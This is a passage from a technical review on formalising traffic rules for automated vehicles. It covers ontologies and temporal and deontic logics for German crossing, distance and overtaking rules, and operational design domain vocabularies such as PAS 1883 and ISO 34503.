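ValidPedestrianCrossing(f₁) ∧ PedestrianNearPedestrianCrossing(f₂) ∧ fact_applies(f₁, true) ∧ fact_applies(f₂, true) ∧ PedestrianCrossingIntention(f₃) → fact_applies(f₃, true)

The variables stand for facts, not for people or places, and no condition links the pedestrian in f₂ to the crossing in f₁. This makes no difference in a scene with one pedestrian and one crossing. But if a scene had two crossings, one valid and one with faded stripes, and a pedestrian stood at the faded one, the rule would still infer an intention to cross, and the car would stop. Right-of-way rules like those Hülsen and colleagues used avoid this problem because their variables stand for particular vehicles and roads.

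The first rule treats anything in the right zone as captured, even if a bus is blocking the view. Salem and colleagues do this because they want to establish what the car should do before anyone decides how its sensors will work. The second rule is harder to justify because it requires both the stripes and the blue sign, although only the stripes are obligatory. A.U.T.O.'s definition of a crossing also depends on the blue sign.

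### A stop and a collision

In scenario A, the reasoner infers that the car must stop. In scenario B, it does not infer that the pedestrian is near the crossing, so it infers no intention to cross and no duty to stop. The car then keeps its lane at the desired speed, as specified, and hits the pedestrian. The collision is hypothetical, since Salem and colleagues did not run a simulation or test a vehicle.

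| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the pedestrian near the crossing in the legal analysis? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the reasoner infer that the pedestrian is near it? | Yes | No |
| What the legal analysis requires | Stop | Stop |
| What the reasoner infers | Stop | Drive on |
| What the reasoner infers after the repair | Stop | Stop |

The legal analysis used "near" in its everyday sense, which includes someone a few steps from the crossing, while the ontology used it to mean the zone beside the crossing.

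The collision required a second step, the conclusion that the car may drive on. None of the four published rules leads to that conclusion, so it must come from another rule or from a convention outside the reasoner. Under the open-world assumption, the missing inference doesn't justify driving on. A safer default would have been to slow down until the reasoner could prove that nobody wanted to cross, which would require a complete list of the people in the scene.

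To repair the specification, Salem and colleagues removed the pedestrian's exact location from the condition, which now requires only that there is a pedestrian at some position. They cite German court decisions that in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross without keeping to the stripes. But the car now stops for everyone standing on the pavement near a crossing, including people who are chatting or waiting for a bus. Read literally, the new condition even includes a pedestrian behind the car who is walking away. Salem and colleagues suggest adding the pedestrian's posture in a later version.

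The repair replaces a condition that was too narrow with one that is too broad. This is the safer error at a crossing, but drivers behind may not expect the car to stop, and none of the published rules lets it move off again while someone remains at the kerb. The broader condition also doesn't follow from § 26, which protects only people who *recognisably* want to cross.

The model could also have been repaired by adding § 1 of the StVO as a knowledge source, which obliges road users not to endanger others, wherever those others are. A rule based on § 1 could make the car brake for a person stepping into its path, even if a court later found that person too far from the stripes to have priority under § 26. With § 26 as its only source, the model contained no general rule to avoid collisions.

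### Why the reasoner found nothing wrong

The specification is consistent both before and after the repair, although the vehicle hits a pedestrian under one version and stops for people at a bus stop under the other. Consistency is therefore no basis for choosing between them.

The check was especially weak here because the four published rules can't contradict one another in any scene. They can conclude that a fact or manoeuvre applies, but not that it doesn't. A contradiction could arise only with other axioms, such as one that forbids inferring two different manoeuvres at once. Even that axiom would not have produced a contradiction in scenario B, where the reasoner inferred only one manoeuvre.

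The reasoner could have detected the fault if the ontology had contained a statement that the fault contradicted. The Phenomenon-Signal Model has a suitable rule, which states that two things in the same zone collide. If Salem and colleagues had included this rule, rules for how the car and the pedestrian move, and an axiom that no required manoeuvre may end in a collision, driving on in scenario B would have produced a contradiction. A consistency check can therefore reveal dangerous behaviour only if the ontology already defines what counts as dangerous.

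Missing concepts are harder to detect. In the second scenario of the 2022 version, a parked car hid the pedestrian. The ontology had no concept of something being hidden from view, so no rule could refer to it and no contradiction could arise. Salem and colleagues acknowledged at the time that automatic checks could find only logical errors and that experts still had to check every scenario.

### Following the assumptions back

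Once an expert had noticed that the car should have stopped in scenario B, the record helped explain why it didn't. The stop depends on the pedestrian's intention to cross, and the intention depends on the pedestrian being near a valid crossing. The crossing was valid in both scenarios, so the "near" condition had to be at fault. The legal analysis lists as an assumption that a position close to the crossing signals an intention to cross. The developers then knew which condition to change and which legal question to look up.

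Salem and colleagues argue that this would be difficult if developers translated traffic rules directly into logic, because the assumptions behind the translation would stay hidden. Their example only partly supports the argument, because with four rules and two scenarios a careful reader could find the fault without any record. The benefit should be greater with hundreds of rules written by different people over several years, but they did not test this or compare how quickly engineers find faults with and without the record.

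A record of each stage of the translation, like the one in the 2022 version, can also help reviewers find errors that its authors missed. § 26 mentions pedestrians and wheelchair users, the rule in ordinary German refers to a "person" waiting to cross, and the SWRL rule requires a pedestrian. Unless the ontology classifies wheelchair users as pedestrians, the car would not stop for someone waiting in a wheelchair. A reviewer can find this error by comparing three lines of text, but would be unlikely to notice it from the SWRL rule alone.

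Salem and colleagues drew the facts as a graph with arrows from each cause to its consequence, so the lawyers in the project did not have to read SWRL. They used the graph to explain the model and to collect missing facts. For systems engineers, they converted the model into a sequence diagram in SysML, a common engineering notation. The diagram does not show which fact causes which, so an engineer tracing the fault in scenario B would have to go back to the ontology or the graph.

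### Why manufacturers need such a record

Salem and colleagues report that ISO 21448 explicitly requires developers to be able to trace the specification and design. It also requires them to identify insufficient specifications that could lead to hazardous behaviour, such as the one in scenario B. But the standard doesn't prescribe how to specify behaviour. The Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis is one possible way to do this.

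The record could also matter in court. German law and the European rules on product liability both treat a faulty design as a defect, judged by the safety that users can justifiably expect. If a car built to the original rules injured someone in scenario B, the manufacturer would have to explain why it had treated people beside the crossing differently. A written assumption backed by a court ruling would help the manufacturer, but one that nobody had checked could help the injured person instead. Salem and colleagues describe the law as of 2024, and a revised EU directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

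The third reason is type approval, by which an authority in the European Union certifies a vehicle model before sale. Approval of an automated vehicle depends on whether it follows local traffic rules, which differ between member states, so an analysis of § 26 does not help in France. The European Union's regulation on approving fully automated vehicles leaves each state free to regulate how they operate in traffic. In a draft of the regulation's annexes, the European Commission (2021) asked manufacturers to list the states and areas where the system's compliance with local traffic rules had been assessed.

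The two new United Nations instruments contain a similar duty. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both require a system to comply with traffic laws and its manufacturer to show in a safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, lists compliance with traffic rules as part of performing the driving task within the ODD. Neither instrument relies on a fixed set of tests, so a manufacturer has to persuade whoever reviews the safety case that its reading of each traffic rule is right.

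The vote in June 2026 did not bring these rules into force. One of the two instruments is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's approvals. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft, with the provisional number 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, and in early December 2026 they still had almost two months to do so. The European Commission (2025) explains that publication in the Official Journal then completes the process in the EU.

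The other instrument, a global technical regulation, takes effect only through national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country in the agreement is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation, but can give notice that it is unable to. Manufacturers also can't yet be sure what evidence of compliance the reviewers will want. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on this question, with a revised version expected in September 2026.

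Recorded assumptions could remain useful after approval. Sidley reports that the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events and learn from them. If the assumption about crossing intentions is recorded, a manufacturer can check it against data from the road. Frequent stops for people who never cross would be evidence that the repaired condition is too broad.

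### From one paragraph to a traffic code

Salem and colleagues drew up nine requirements for a behaviour specification and consider five met, including consistency. They did not assess how well the specification adapts when laws or technical limits change, and they left identifying the vehicle's required capabilities for future work. They also judged the manoeuvres only qualitatively and did not apply the method to scenarios with numerical values. A numerical version would have to define "near" in metres, and would then have the same borderline cases as the 4-metre threshold in A.U.T.O.

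The legal basis is small as well. The example uses only part of § 26, which also forbids overtaking at a crossing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a Chinese method for testing whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules, with 398 evaluation criteria for 12 driving tasks. These criteria serve a different purpose, so they give only a rough idea of how much lies beyond one paragraph about crossings. The example also doesn't include a real conflict between laws, although resolving such conflicts is one of the main reasons for distinguishing norm behaviour from target behaviour.

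The method also involves a lot of manual work. An engineer enters the objects in each scenario by hand, and the reasoner can't detect an object placed in the wrong zone. The reasoning is automatic, but it produces every statement that follows from the model, and a person has to recognise and ignore the redundant ones. If entering and checking a scene took 15 minutes (an invented figure), the 1,016 scenes that Bagschik and colleagues generated for a single motorway layout would take one person more than six weeks.

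Salem and colleagues did not investigate whether their implementation scales or whether it takes more effort than other model-based methods. They suggest generating the entries automatically from a scenario language that industry tools already support. This would reduce manual data entry, but a lawyer would still have to decide for each scene whether the person on the pavement wants to cross.

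## Traffic rules in other logics: time, quantities and exceptions

The four published rules for § 26 contain no speeds, distances, durations or exceptions. Other traffic rules need all of these. Under § 4(1) of the StVO, drivers must generally keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop if it suddenly brakes. The necessary gap depends on speeds and braking distances. If another car cuts in, the driver needs a few seconds to restore the gap. The word "generally" allows for exceptions.

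OWL is poorly suited to such rules. It can compare a speed with a fixed number, but it can't calculate a braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. SWRL rules can do the arithmetic for particular vehicles, but a reasoner can't use them to prove that a certain gap is always sufficient. OWL also has no operators for time, so Westhofen and colleagues had to add them to their query language. Exceptions are a more basic problem for OWL.

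### An "unless" rule in OWL

The French traffic code requires vehicles to stay on the roadway "except in case of absolute emergency". *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) discusses this rule because an automated vehicle that follows the law too strictly can get stuck.

An engineer could start with the main rule:

Vehicle ⊑ MustStayOnRoadway

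If the A-Box states that c is a vehicle, the reasoner infers that c must stay on the roadway. If an emergency then arises and the engineer adds the fact InEmergency(c), the reasoner still draws this inference because, as with the hidden give-way sign, the new fact doesn't cancel it. Also adding an axiom that vehicles in an emergency don't have to stay on the roadway makes the ontology inconsistent.

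The engineer could instead write the exception into the condition:

Vehicle ⊓ ¬InEmergency ⊑ MustStayOnRoadway

This avoids the contradiction. But because of the open-world assumption, someone would have to state for every ordinary vehicle, at every moment, that it is not in an emergency, and do the same for every other exception in the traffic code.

### Overtaking in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has time operators like those in Westhofen and colleagues' query language. The only one used in the formulas below is G ("globally"), which means "at every moment".

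Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, translated part of the German rules on overtaking into three LTL formulas:

| § 5(4) StVO, in short | Formula |
|---|---|
| Don't endanger anyone behind you when moving left | G(begin_overtaking → safe_distance_behind) |
| Return to the right lane as soon as possible | G(merging ↔ safe_to_return) |
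| Don't obstruct the vehicle you are overtaking | G(finish_overtaking → safe_distance_behind) |

This step, called "codification", leaves terms such as "overtaking" undefined. A further step, called "concretisation", defines each term by positions and speeds. Overtaking has four key moments: the car touches the lane divider, enters the left lane completely, touches the divider again, and is completely back in its original lane.

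They tested the formulas on a single simulated manoeuvre, produced by a controller for automated vehicles. The car satisfied the rules about endangering and obstructing others but violated the rule about returning. The double arrow in that rule's formula requires "merging" and "safe to return" to be true at exactly the same moments. But "merging" is true only at the instant when the car touches the divider on its way back, while the gap normally stays large enough afterwards. Almost any ordinary manoeuvre would therefore violate the formula.

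Rizaldi and colleagues note that the car satisfies a weaker version, G(merging → safe_to_return), but it doesn't require the car to return, so a driver who stayed in the left lane for an hour would comply. A better formula might give the car five seconds to start merging once the gap is large enough. LTL is unsuitable for this because its operators have no durations, as *TR2MTL* (2024), a paper on drafting formulas with language models, points out.

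### Proving that a gap is safe

The terms in these formulas need mathematics that LTL lacks, so Rizaldi and colleagues use higher-order logic. This logic can make statements about functions and sets as well as individual things, which lets it describe a car's position as a function of time. Because no program can answer every question in this logic, people write the proofs themselves, and a program called Isabelle checks each step.

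The Vienna Convention describes a safe distance by its purpose, avoiding a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes hard, but gives no formula. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff derived a formula and proved it correct.

It may seem enough to check that the rear car would come to a stop behind the front one. An example with invented numbers shows that it isn't. A car is travelling at 30 m/s, 10 metres behind a lorry travelling at 20 m/s. Both brake at the same moment, the car at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 4 m/s². The car needs 56.25 metres to stop and the lorry needs 50, so on paper the car stops 3.75 metres behind the lorry. But the car is much faster at first, and it hits the lorry after about 1.4 seconds. In this situation, the safe distance is

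(v_car − v_lorry)² / (2 × (b_car − b_lorry)) = 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres,

where v is the speed and b the braking deceleration. The proof establishes which formula applies in which case and that no case is missing. Most of the earlier formulas that Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff reviewed assumed that all vehicles brake equally hard, which rules out this kind of crash by assumption.

They ran the resulting program on recorded traffic from US Highway 101. It checked 3.9 million data points in under three minutes and classified 99.74% as safe. This figure assumes that drivers react instantly, and the later work on overtaking added a reaction time. The proof also depends on the braking values. For cars, the team used 7.84 m/s², based on tyre friction on a dry road, so the result would be wrong on ice. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) published the proofs in an online archive, where others can rerun them.

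### A distance rule with a time limit

Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits to the operators of temporal logic. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used it in 2020 for rules on German motorways. Their rule on safe distances concerns the automated vehicle, called "ego", and any other vehicle o:

G( in_same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front_of(ego, o) ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(o, ego)) ) → keeps_safe_distance(ego, o) )

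| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(φ) | φ is true at every moment until the end of the recording |
| F(φ) | φ is true now or at some later moment |
| P(φ) | φ was true at the previous moment |
| O[0, 3 s](φ) | φ was true at least once in the last three seconds |

The part with P is true at the moment a cut-in starts, when the other vehicle is cutting in but was not a moment before. The whole formula means that ego must always keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle started to cut in during the last three seconds.

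Another rule, about motorway entrances, uses the operator F. Ego must not move into the right lane if a vehicle ahead on the access ramp will later enter the motorway. A program can check this in a recording by looking ahead, but a car on the road would have to predict what the other driver will do.

To calculate the safe distance, Maierhofer and colleagues use this formula:

d = v_ego² / (2 × b_ego) − v_o² / (2 × b_o) + v_ego × t

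They assume that ego can brake at 10 m/s² and the other vehicle at 10.5 m/s², and that ego reacts within t = 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9 = 11.1 metres. This is much shorter than the 54 metres that German drivers learn to leave at this speed (half the speedometer reading, in metres).

They checked more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from the highD recordings of motorway traffic:

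| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| Not passing faster traffic lanes on the right | 99.2% |
| Not obstructing the flow of traffic | 99.8% |
| Stopping, turning round or reversing, emergency lane | 100% each |
| All of these rules | 36.6% |

The violation rates for the individual rules add up to about 65%, while about 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule. Fewer than 2% can therefore have broken more than one, so most drivers who followed too closely were not speeding. The three results of 100% do not show that the formulas would detect a violation, because the situations in question did not occur in the recordings.

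The 62.9% for safe distance and the 99.74% from Highway 101 measure different things, so both can be correct. Maierhofer and colleagues counted vehicles, and a vehicle failed if it was too close at any moment. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff counted the moments at which vehicles kept a safe distance. A driver who is too close for one second out of a hundred fails in the first study and counts as 99% safe in the second. The roads and assumed reaction times also differed.

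*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, later extended the approach to intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. A 2025 survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, notes a further advantage of temporal logics in that they let a program measure how well a vehicle complies as well as whether it does. For example, if the actual gap exceeds the required one by 12, 3 and 5 metres at three moments, the vehicle complies with a margin of 3 metres. If the gap is 2 metres too short at a fourth moment, the margin falls to −2 metres.

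### Adding exceptions without rewriting the rule

The cut-in exception is part of the formula's condition, as exceptions are in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020). This works better here than in OWL because the monitoring program receives a value of true or false for every condition at every moment. If the data show no cut-in, the value is false. But the value is also false if the sensors missed a cut-in, and the program would then wrongly report a violation by ego when another driver had closed the gap.

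The conditions also become long when a rule has many exceptions, and lawmakers can add more. Defeasible deontic logic keeps each exception in a rule of its own. "Deontic" means that the logic has operators for obligation [O], prohibition [F] and permission [P]. "Defeasible" means that a stronger rule can defeat a conclusion. In this logic, the French rule could look like this:

r₁: Vehicle(x) ⇒ [O] OnRoadway(x)

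r₂: Vehicle(x) ∧ InEmergency(x) ⇒ [P] ¬OnRoadway(x)

r₂ > r₁

The arrow ⇒ means "normally implies", and the last line gives r₂ priority over r₁. Given only that c is a vehicle, the program concludes that c must stay on the roadway. If someone adds that c is in an emergency, both rules apply, but r₂ overrides r₁ and the program withdraws the obligation. If lawmakers added another exception, the program would need one more rule and one more priority, but r₁ would not change.

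Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues used this approach to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia (in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023, *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*). They did this by hand in four steps. They broke the text into statements that can be true or false, such as that a vehicle is signalling right, identified what the law requires, forbids or permits, arranged the statements into if-then rules, and wrote the rules in defeasible deontic logic.

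One Queensland rule forbids overtaking certain long vehicles on the right while they are turning right, unless it is safe to do so. The logic represents "unless" well as a priority between two rules, but someone still has to define "safe", for example with a formula like the one for safe distances.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes a vehicle can't satisfy every rule, and no law states which one to break. In 2019, Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks" for this problem. As Salem and colleagues explain, a rulebook measures how badly a planned manoeuvre violates each rule and ranks the rules by importance. The best plan is the one that violates the rules least, with more important rules taking priority.

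Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and a solid line separates it from a free opposite lane. The numbers are invented:

| | Collision | Distance driven over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the lorry | None | 0 m | 600 s |
| Drive round it | None | 25 m | 10 s |

If the rule about solid lines ranks above the rule about delays, the car waits, however long it takes; if it ranks below, the car drives round the lorry. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, in which case neither plan would rank above the other and the developers would need another way to choose.

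Bhuiyan and colleagues report that Censi's team tested the idea with 15 rules in three kinds of situation, including an unavoidable collision, and that other countries would need different priorities. Salem and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't explain how to choose a rulebook for a given situation. Later work introduced rulebooks that adapt to the situation, but developers still have to justify each ranking. In the lorry example, a fixed ranking treats a ten-second wait the same as a ten-minute wait, although ten seconds is a poor reason to cross a solid line and ten minutes may be a good one.

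Developers also need to find the conflicts before they can rank the rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) suggests turning each rule into a timed automaton (a state machine with clocks) and running several in parallel to find rules that may conflict. The 2025 survey also describes methods that systematically relax lower-priority rules when a vehicle can't follow every rule.

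### Do formulas hide the assumptions?

A lawyer can't easily check a formula with nested temporal operators. Irvine and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed writing the rules of the road in structured natural language as an intermediate step. An invented example is "WHEN a vehicle is ahead in the same lane, UNLESS it started to cut in less than 3 seconds ago, the driver MUST keep a safe distance." A lawyer can compare this line with the statute, and an engineer can compare it with the formula. According to Salem and colleagues, the structured language makes it easier to trace a term back to its source, but a program still needs a fully formal version.

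Salem and colleagues object that translating rules straight into logic hides the assumptions behind them, and they criticise the work of Rizaldi, Maierhofer and Westhofen, among others, on these grounds. Lawmakers leave many terms vague on purpose, so translators have to supply their own interpretations, some of them numerical.

This criticism only partly fits Maierhofer and colleagues, who first write each rule in ordinary language so that lawyers can check it. They also list the relevant paragraph of the law for each formula and publish the values they use. But they don't give a legal reason for each value, and a court would want to know why they chose a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. With a reaction time of one second, the safe distance in the example above would rise from 11 to 32 metres.

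The main argument for explicit formulas is that people can test them. Rizaldi and colleagues want to use them to determine from a vehicle's recorded data whether it broke the law, and to give engineers a clear requirement to build to. In their own test, a single simulated manoeuvre showed that the rule about returning to the right lane was too strict. Reading the StVO would not have revealed this, because its wording, "as soon as possible", sounds reasonable.

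Close reading can also find errors. Maierhofer and colleagues define unnecessary braking with a formula of this form:

unnecessary_braking ↔ (acceleration < 0 → braking abruptly without a reason)

An if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the definition, read literally, applies to every car that is *not* braking. The arrow should have been an "and". The software must have used a different condition, because almost 95% of vehicles complied with the rule. The slip is small, but it means a reviewer can't rely on the published formula to know what the program checked.

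*Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* criticises earlier work, including that of Maierhofer and of Rizaldi and Althoff, for not verifying that its formalisations benefit real automated driving systems. The published tests used human drivers and a simulated manoeuvre, which supports this criticism. Testers also need to know the right result to recognise a wrong one, and for traffic rules this usually means asking a lawyer.

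### Agreeing on what the words mean

Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues describe such a collaboration in the proceedings edited by Borges and colleagues. They worked with a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company to formalise 111 rules of the StVO for motorway driving. The lawyers defined the terms in each rule, then the terms in those definitions, until the remaining terms referred only to things that a perception system could be expected to recognise.

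They call the central difficulty the "congruence problem". Each person, and the finished system, connects a word s with a set of things C(s). Two of them are congruent if they connect every word they share with the same things:

C₁(s) = C₂(s) for every shared word s

For example, a lawyer may count a tram as a vehicle, while an engineer may have trained the perception software only on vehicles with road wheels. Both would approve the formula for safe distances, which is correct, but the car might drive too close to the tram. No test on a motorway would reveal the problem.

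Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues want a legal expert to agree whenever the system judges a situation to be lawful, but they don't expect perfect agreement. They therefore wrote two versions of each rule, one to confirm compliance and one to confirm a violation, similar to the upper and lower approximations in A.U.T.O. They interpret "generally" in the distance rule as excluding vehicles in a convoy. The version for violations also requires a speed above 10 m/s, because different standards apply when traffic is just starting to move. If a car outside a convoy follows too closely at 15 m/s, the program reports a violation. At 5 m/s, it confirms neither compliance nor a violation, and a person has to decide.

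The 111 rules required more than 600 terms. Just under 60 of these could not be completely defined, and about half of those were vague legal concepts. Because rules share terms, these gaps affected a larger proportion of the rules, and the team completely formalised only 62% of them. The team then tested 26 rules in simulated traffic, with at least one case of compliance and one violation for each.

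About half of the terms, such as "vehicle" and "in front of", are defined in a description-logic ontology, while the rules are written in a temporal logic. Description logic is well suited to defining kinds of things and how they relate, and temporal logic to stating what must happen and when. The ontology also gave the team a fixed list of terms, which they had to match with the simulator's own before the program could check any simulated traffic.

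The other formalisations would also benefit from a shared vocabulary. Rizaldi and colleagues define a lane by its left and right boundaries, in a way that excludes lanes with a 90-degree bend. Maierhofer and colleagues build lanes from short segments and record whether each segment belongs to the main carriageway, a ramp or the hard shoulder. A rule about hard shoulders that works with Maierhofer and colleagues' definition would have nothing to refer to in Rizaldi and colleagues' definition.

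Overtaking is a harder case. The program by Rizaldi and colleagues detects it when a car moves one lane to the left and later returns, without checking whether the car passed anyone. It therefore counts a driver who moves over to let someone join the motorway and then moves back as overtaking, but not a driver who passes three lorries and stays in the left lane. As a result, the rule against endangering traffic behind never applies to the second driver's lane change. Isabelle checked that the program detects these lane changes correctly, but it can't check whether they are what the StVO means by overtaking. An ontology that defined overtaking as passing another road user would make the difference visible, because lane changes alone would not determine whether either driver had overtaken.

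## Standard vocabularies for operating conditions

Vague terms are also a problem when engineers describe where and when a vehicle may drive. In A.U.T.O., heavy rain starts at 10 mm per hour. In the British Standards Institution's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a specification known as PAS 1883, it starts at 7.6 mm per hour. If a vehicle's ODD excludes "heavy rain", a shower of 9 mm per hour is outside the ODD under PAS 1883 but inside it under A.U.T.O.

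PAS 1883 informed the international standard ISO 34503 (2023). BSI withdrew PAS 1883 on 25 March 2025 and replaced it with *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard.

### Scenery, environment and dynamic elements

Both standards sort operating conditions into three branches:

| Branch | Main groups in PAS 1883 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, fixed and temporary road structures | A school zone, a bus lane, a mini-roundabout, a tunnel, roadworks |
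| Environmental conditions | Weather, particulates, illumination, connectivity | Wind, fog, low sun, a 4G signal |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic, the automated vehicle itself | Traffic density, an ambulance, the vehicle's own speed |

ISO defines scenery as everything that can't move, but notes that this includes traffic lights and movable bridges, which change without going anywhere.

The branches don't match the layer models. BSI lists an icy road under scenery, as a condition of the road surface, while the six-layer city model puts it under environmental conditions. So an engineer converting a scene from one scheme to the other has to move some items individually.

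Many attributes have units and thresholds. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux, with "low-ambient lighting" in between. Snow is light if visibility is above 1 km and heavy if it is below 500 metres. For rain, BSI also requires the ODD to state the period and area over which rainfall was measured. Averaged over an otherwise dry hour, ten minutes of rain at 40 mm per hour would come to 6.7 mm per hour and count as moderate.

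### A shuttle from a station to a hospital

Suppose that a British town wants a driverless shuttle to run between its station and its hospital, partly on a quiet road and partly across a pedestrian square. Its ODD could look like this:

| Branch | Attribute | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | A mapped area around the station and hospital |
| | Type of drivable area | Minor roads, shared space |
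| | Surface | Asphalt or cobblestones, dry or wet |
| | Junctions | T-junctions |
| | Special structures | Pedestrian crossings |
| Environmental conditions | Wind | Average up to 10 m/s over ten minutes, gusts up to 15 m/s |
| | Rain | Up to 7.6 mm per hour, averaged over one minute at a local gauge |
| | Illumination | Daytime |
| | Connectivity | GPS and a 4G signal |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic | Cars, vans, vulnerable road users |
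| | Speed of the shuttle | Up to 15 mph, or 10 mph in rain |

BSI lets authors choose how much detail to give, but an ODD that names a whole group includes everything in it. The "vulnerable road users" in this ODD therefore include horse riders and people on mobility scooters, so the developers need evidence that the shuttle can handle both.

The last row contains a dependency, because 12 mph and light rain are each within the shuttle's limits but the combination is not. BSI warns that a table may not capture such dependencies and suggests using sentences instead, as in this exception from one of its examples: "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]."

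BSI gives both forms for the Capri project's vehicle trial in the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The table allows snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", but the sentences allow them without a limit. Another example, read literally, allows only bends with a radius of less than 1/500 of a metre, or 2 millimetres. The intended limit was presumably a radius of at least 500 metres.

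### The ODD as a set of combinations

Shakeri writes the operational domain (OD), the set of all combinations of attribute values, as a product in which each D is the set of possible values of one attribute:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Shakeri's (2024) talk *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles* gives the example of an operational domain defined by three road types (motorway, regional, rural) and a yes-or-no attribute for the presence of a pedestrian. This domain has six elements, one for each combination. The current operational domain (COD) is always one of these elements, for example (regional, true).

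The ODD specification is a condition that combines simple comparisons using "not" (¬) and "and" (∧). The ODD is the set of all elements that satisfy it. Monitoring the ODD while driving then means checking one condition:

COD ∈ ODD ⟺ the COD satisfies the specification

With the specification "road = motorway ∧ pedestrian = false", the ODD contains only (motorway, false). The slide mistakenly shows (motorway, true), which would restrict the vehicle to motorways with a pedestrian on them.

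Shakeri objects to the term "ODD taxonomy", which the standards use for their lists of attributes. The lists describe the operational domain, which is the same for every vehicle, whereas an ODD belongs to one system and changes with its sensors and design. A town could use the same list to describe its streets before choosing a shuttle.

The text and the formula in Shakeri's motorway example disagree about pedestrians as well as about a speed of exactly 60 km/h. The text limits the automated vehicle to motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", but the formula requires that no pedestrian is present. If someone gets out of a broken-down car, pedestrians are still prohibited but one is present, so the automated vehicle is inside its ODD according to the text and outside it according to the formula.

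### Conditions that are known in advance

An ODD should distinguish the rule against pedestrians on a motorway from the actual absence of pedestrians, because the rule is known before a vehicle joins the motorway, but no one can know then whether someone will get out of a car. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from the British innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, calls an ODD "reasonable" if it contains only conditions that people can predict before the vehicle commits to entering them.

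An operational design domain (ODD) of urban roads in daylight is reasonable because the roads are mapped and the hours of daylight are known. An ODD of multi-lane highways on which nobody overtakes the vehicle is unreasonable because another driver could overtake at any moment. An ODD without cyclists may be reasonable if the vehicle stays on roads with restricted access. Catapult adds that road rules don't reliably predict what people do, so an ODD may need to specify both the rules and the behaviour the vehicle can handle.

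Catapult proposes this test for Level 4 vehicles, which can't rely on a driver to take over. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that Shakeri uses as an example, works only in heavy traffic on German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Traffic can clear at any moment, but the driver can then take over.

Rain is a borderline case for the shuttle. The operator can check the forecast before each trip, but Catapult notes that forecasts lack the detail a sensor model would need. BSI also warns that rain at the vehicle's location can be much heavier than the average. The operator could cancel trips when the forecast is close to the limit, but the shuttle would still need a safe way to stop in a sudden downpour.

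### Groups that cut across a hierarchy

A hierarchy keeps an ODD short, because "all urban roads" can replace a long list. But in a strict hierarchy each item has only one parent, so the first division determines which groups have a name:

- **Urban roads:** urban dual carriageway, urban single carriageway
- **Rural roads:** rural dual carriageway, rural single carriageway

This hierarchy has no term for "all dual carriageways" because urban and rural ones are in different branches, so an author has to list both. If it divided roads into dual and single carriageways first, it would instead lack a term for "all urban roads".

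The problem grows with each additional property. If roads are also either lit or unlit, an author can define 27 groups by fixing some, all or none of the three properties. A strict hierarchy has names for only 15 of them. Catapult suggests predefined lists as an alternative, in which an item can appear more than once, but warns that a standards body would have to maintain many of them. If authors wrote their own, a reviewer could not rely on a list called "animals commonly found on UK roads" to be complete.

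In description logic, a class can have several parents, and its members can follow from a definition:

DualCarriageway ≡ Road ⊓ ∃hasLayout.DualLayout

A reasoner would find the urban and rural dual carriageways on its own. If a later version added suburban roads and someone had recorded their layout, the reasoner would also find the suburban dual carriageways, which an author's list of two items would omit.

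### Conditions that depend on each other

Some restrictions apply only to a combination of conditions. Catapult gives the example of a priority junction (where one road has priority over another) with a speed limit above 40 mph. A vehicle might be able to handle all junctions except these:

| | Limit of 40 mph or less | Limit above 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Priority junction | Allowed | Not allowed |
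| Roundabout | Allowed | Allowed |

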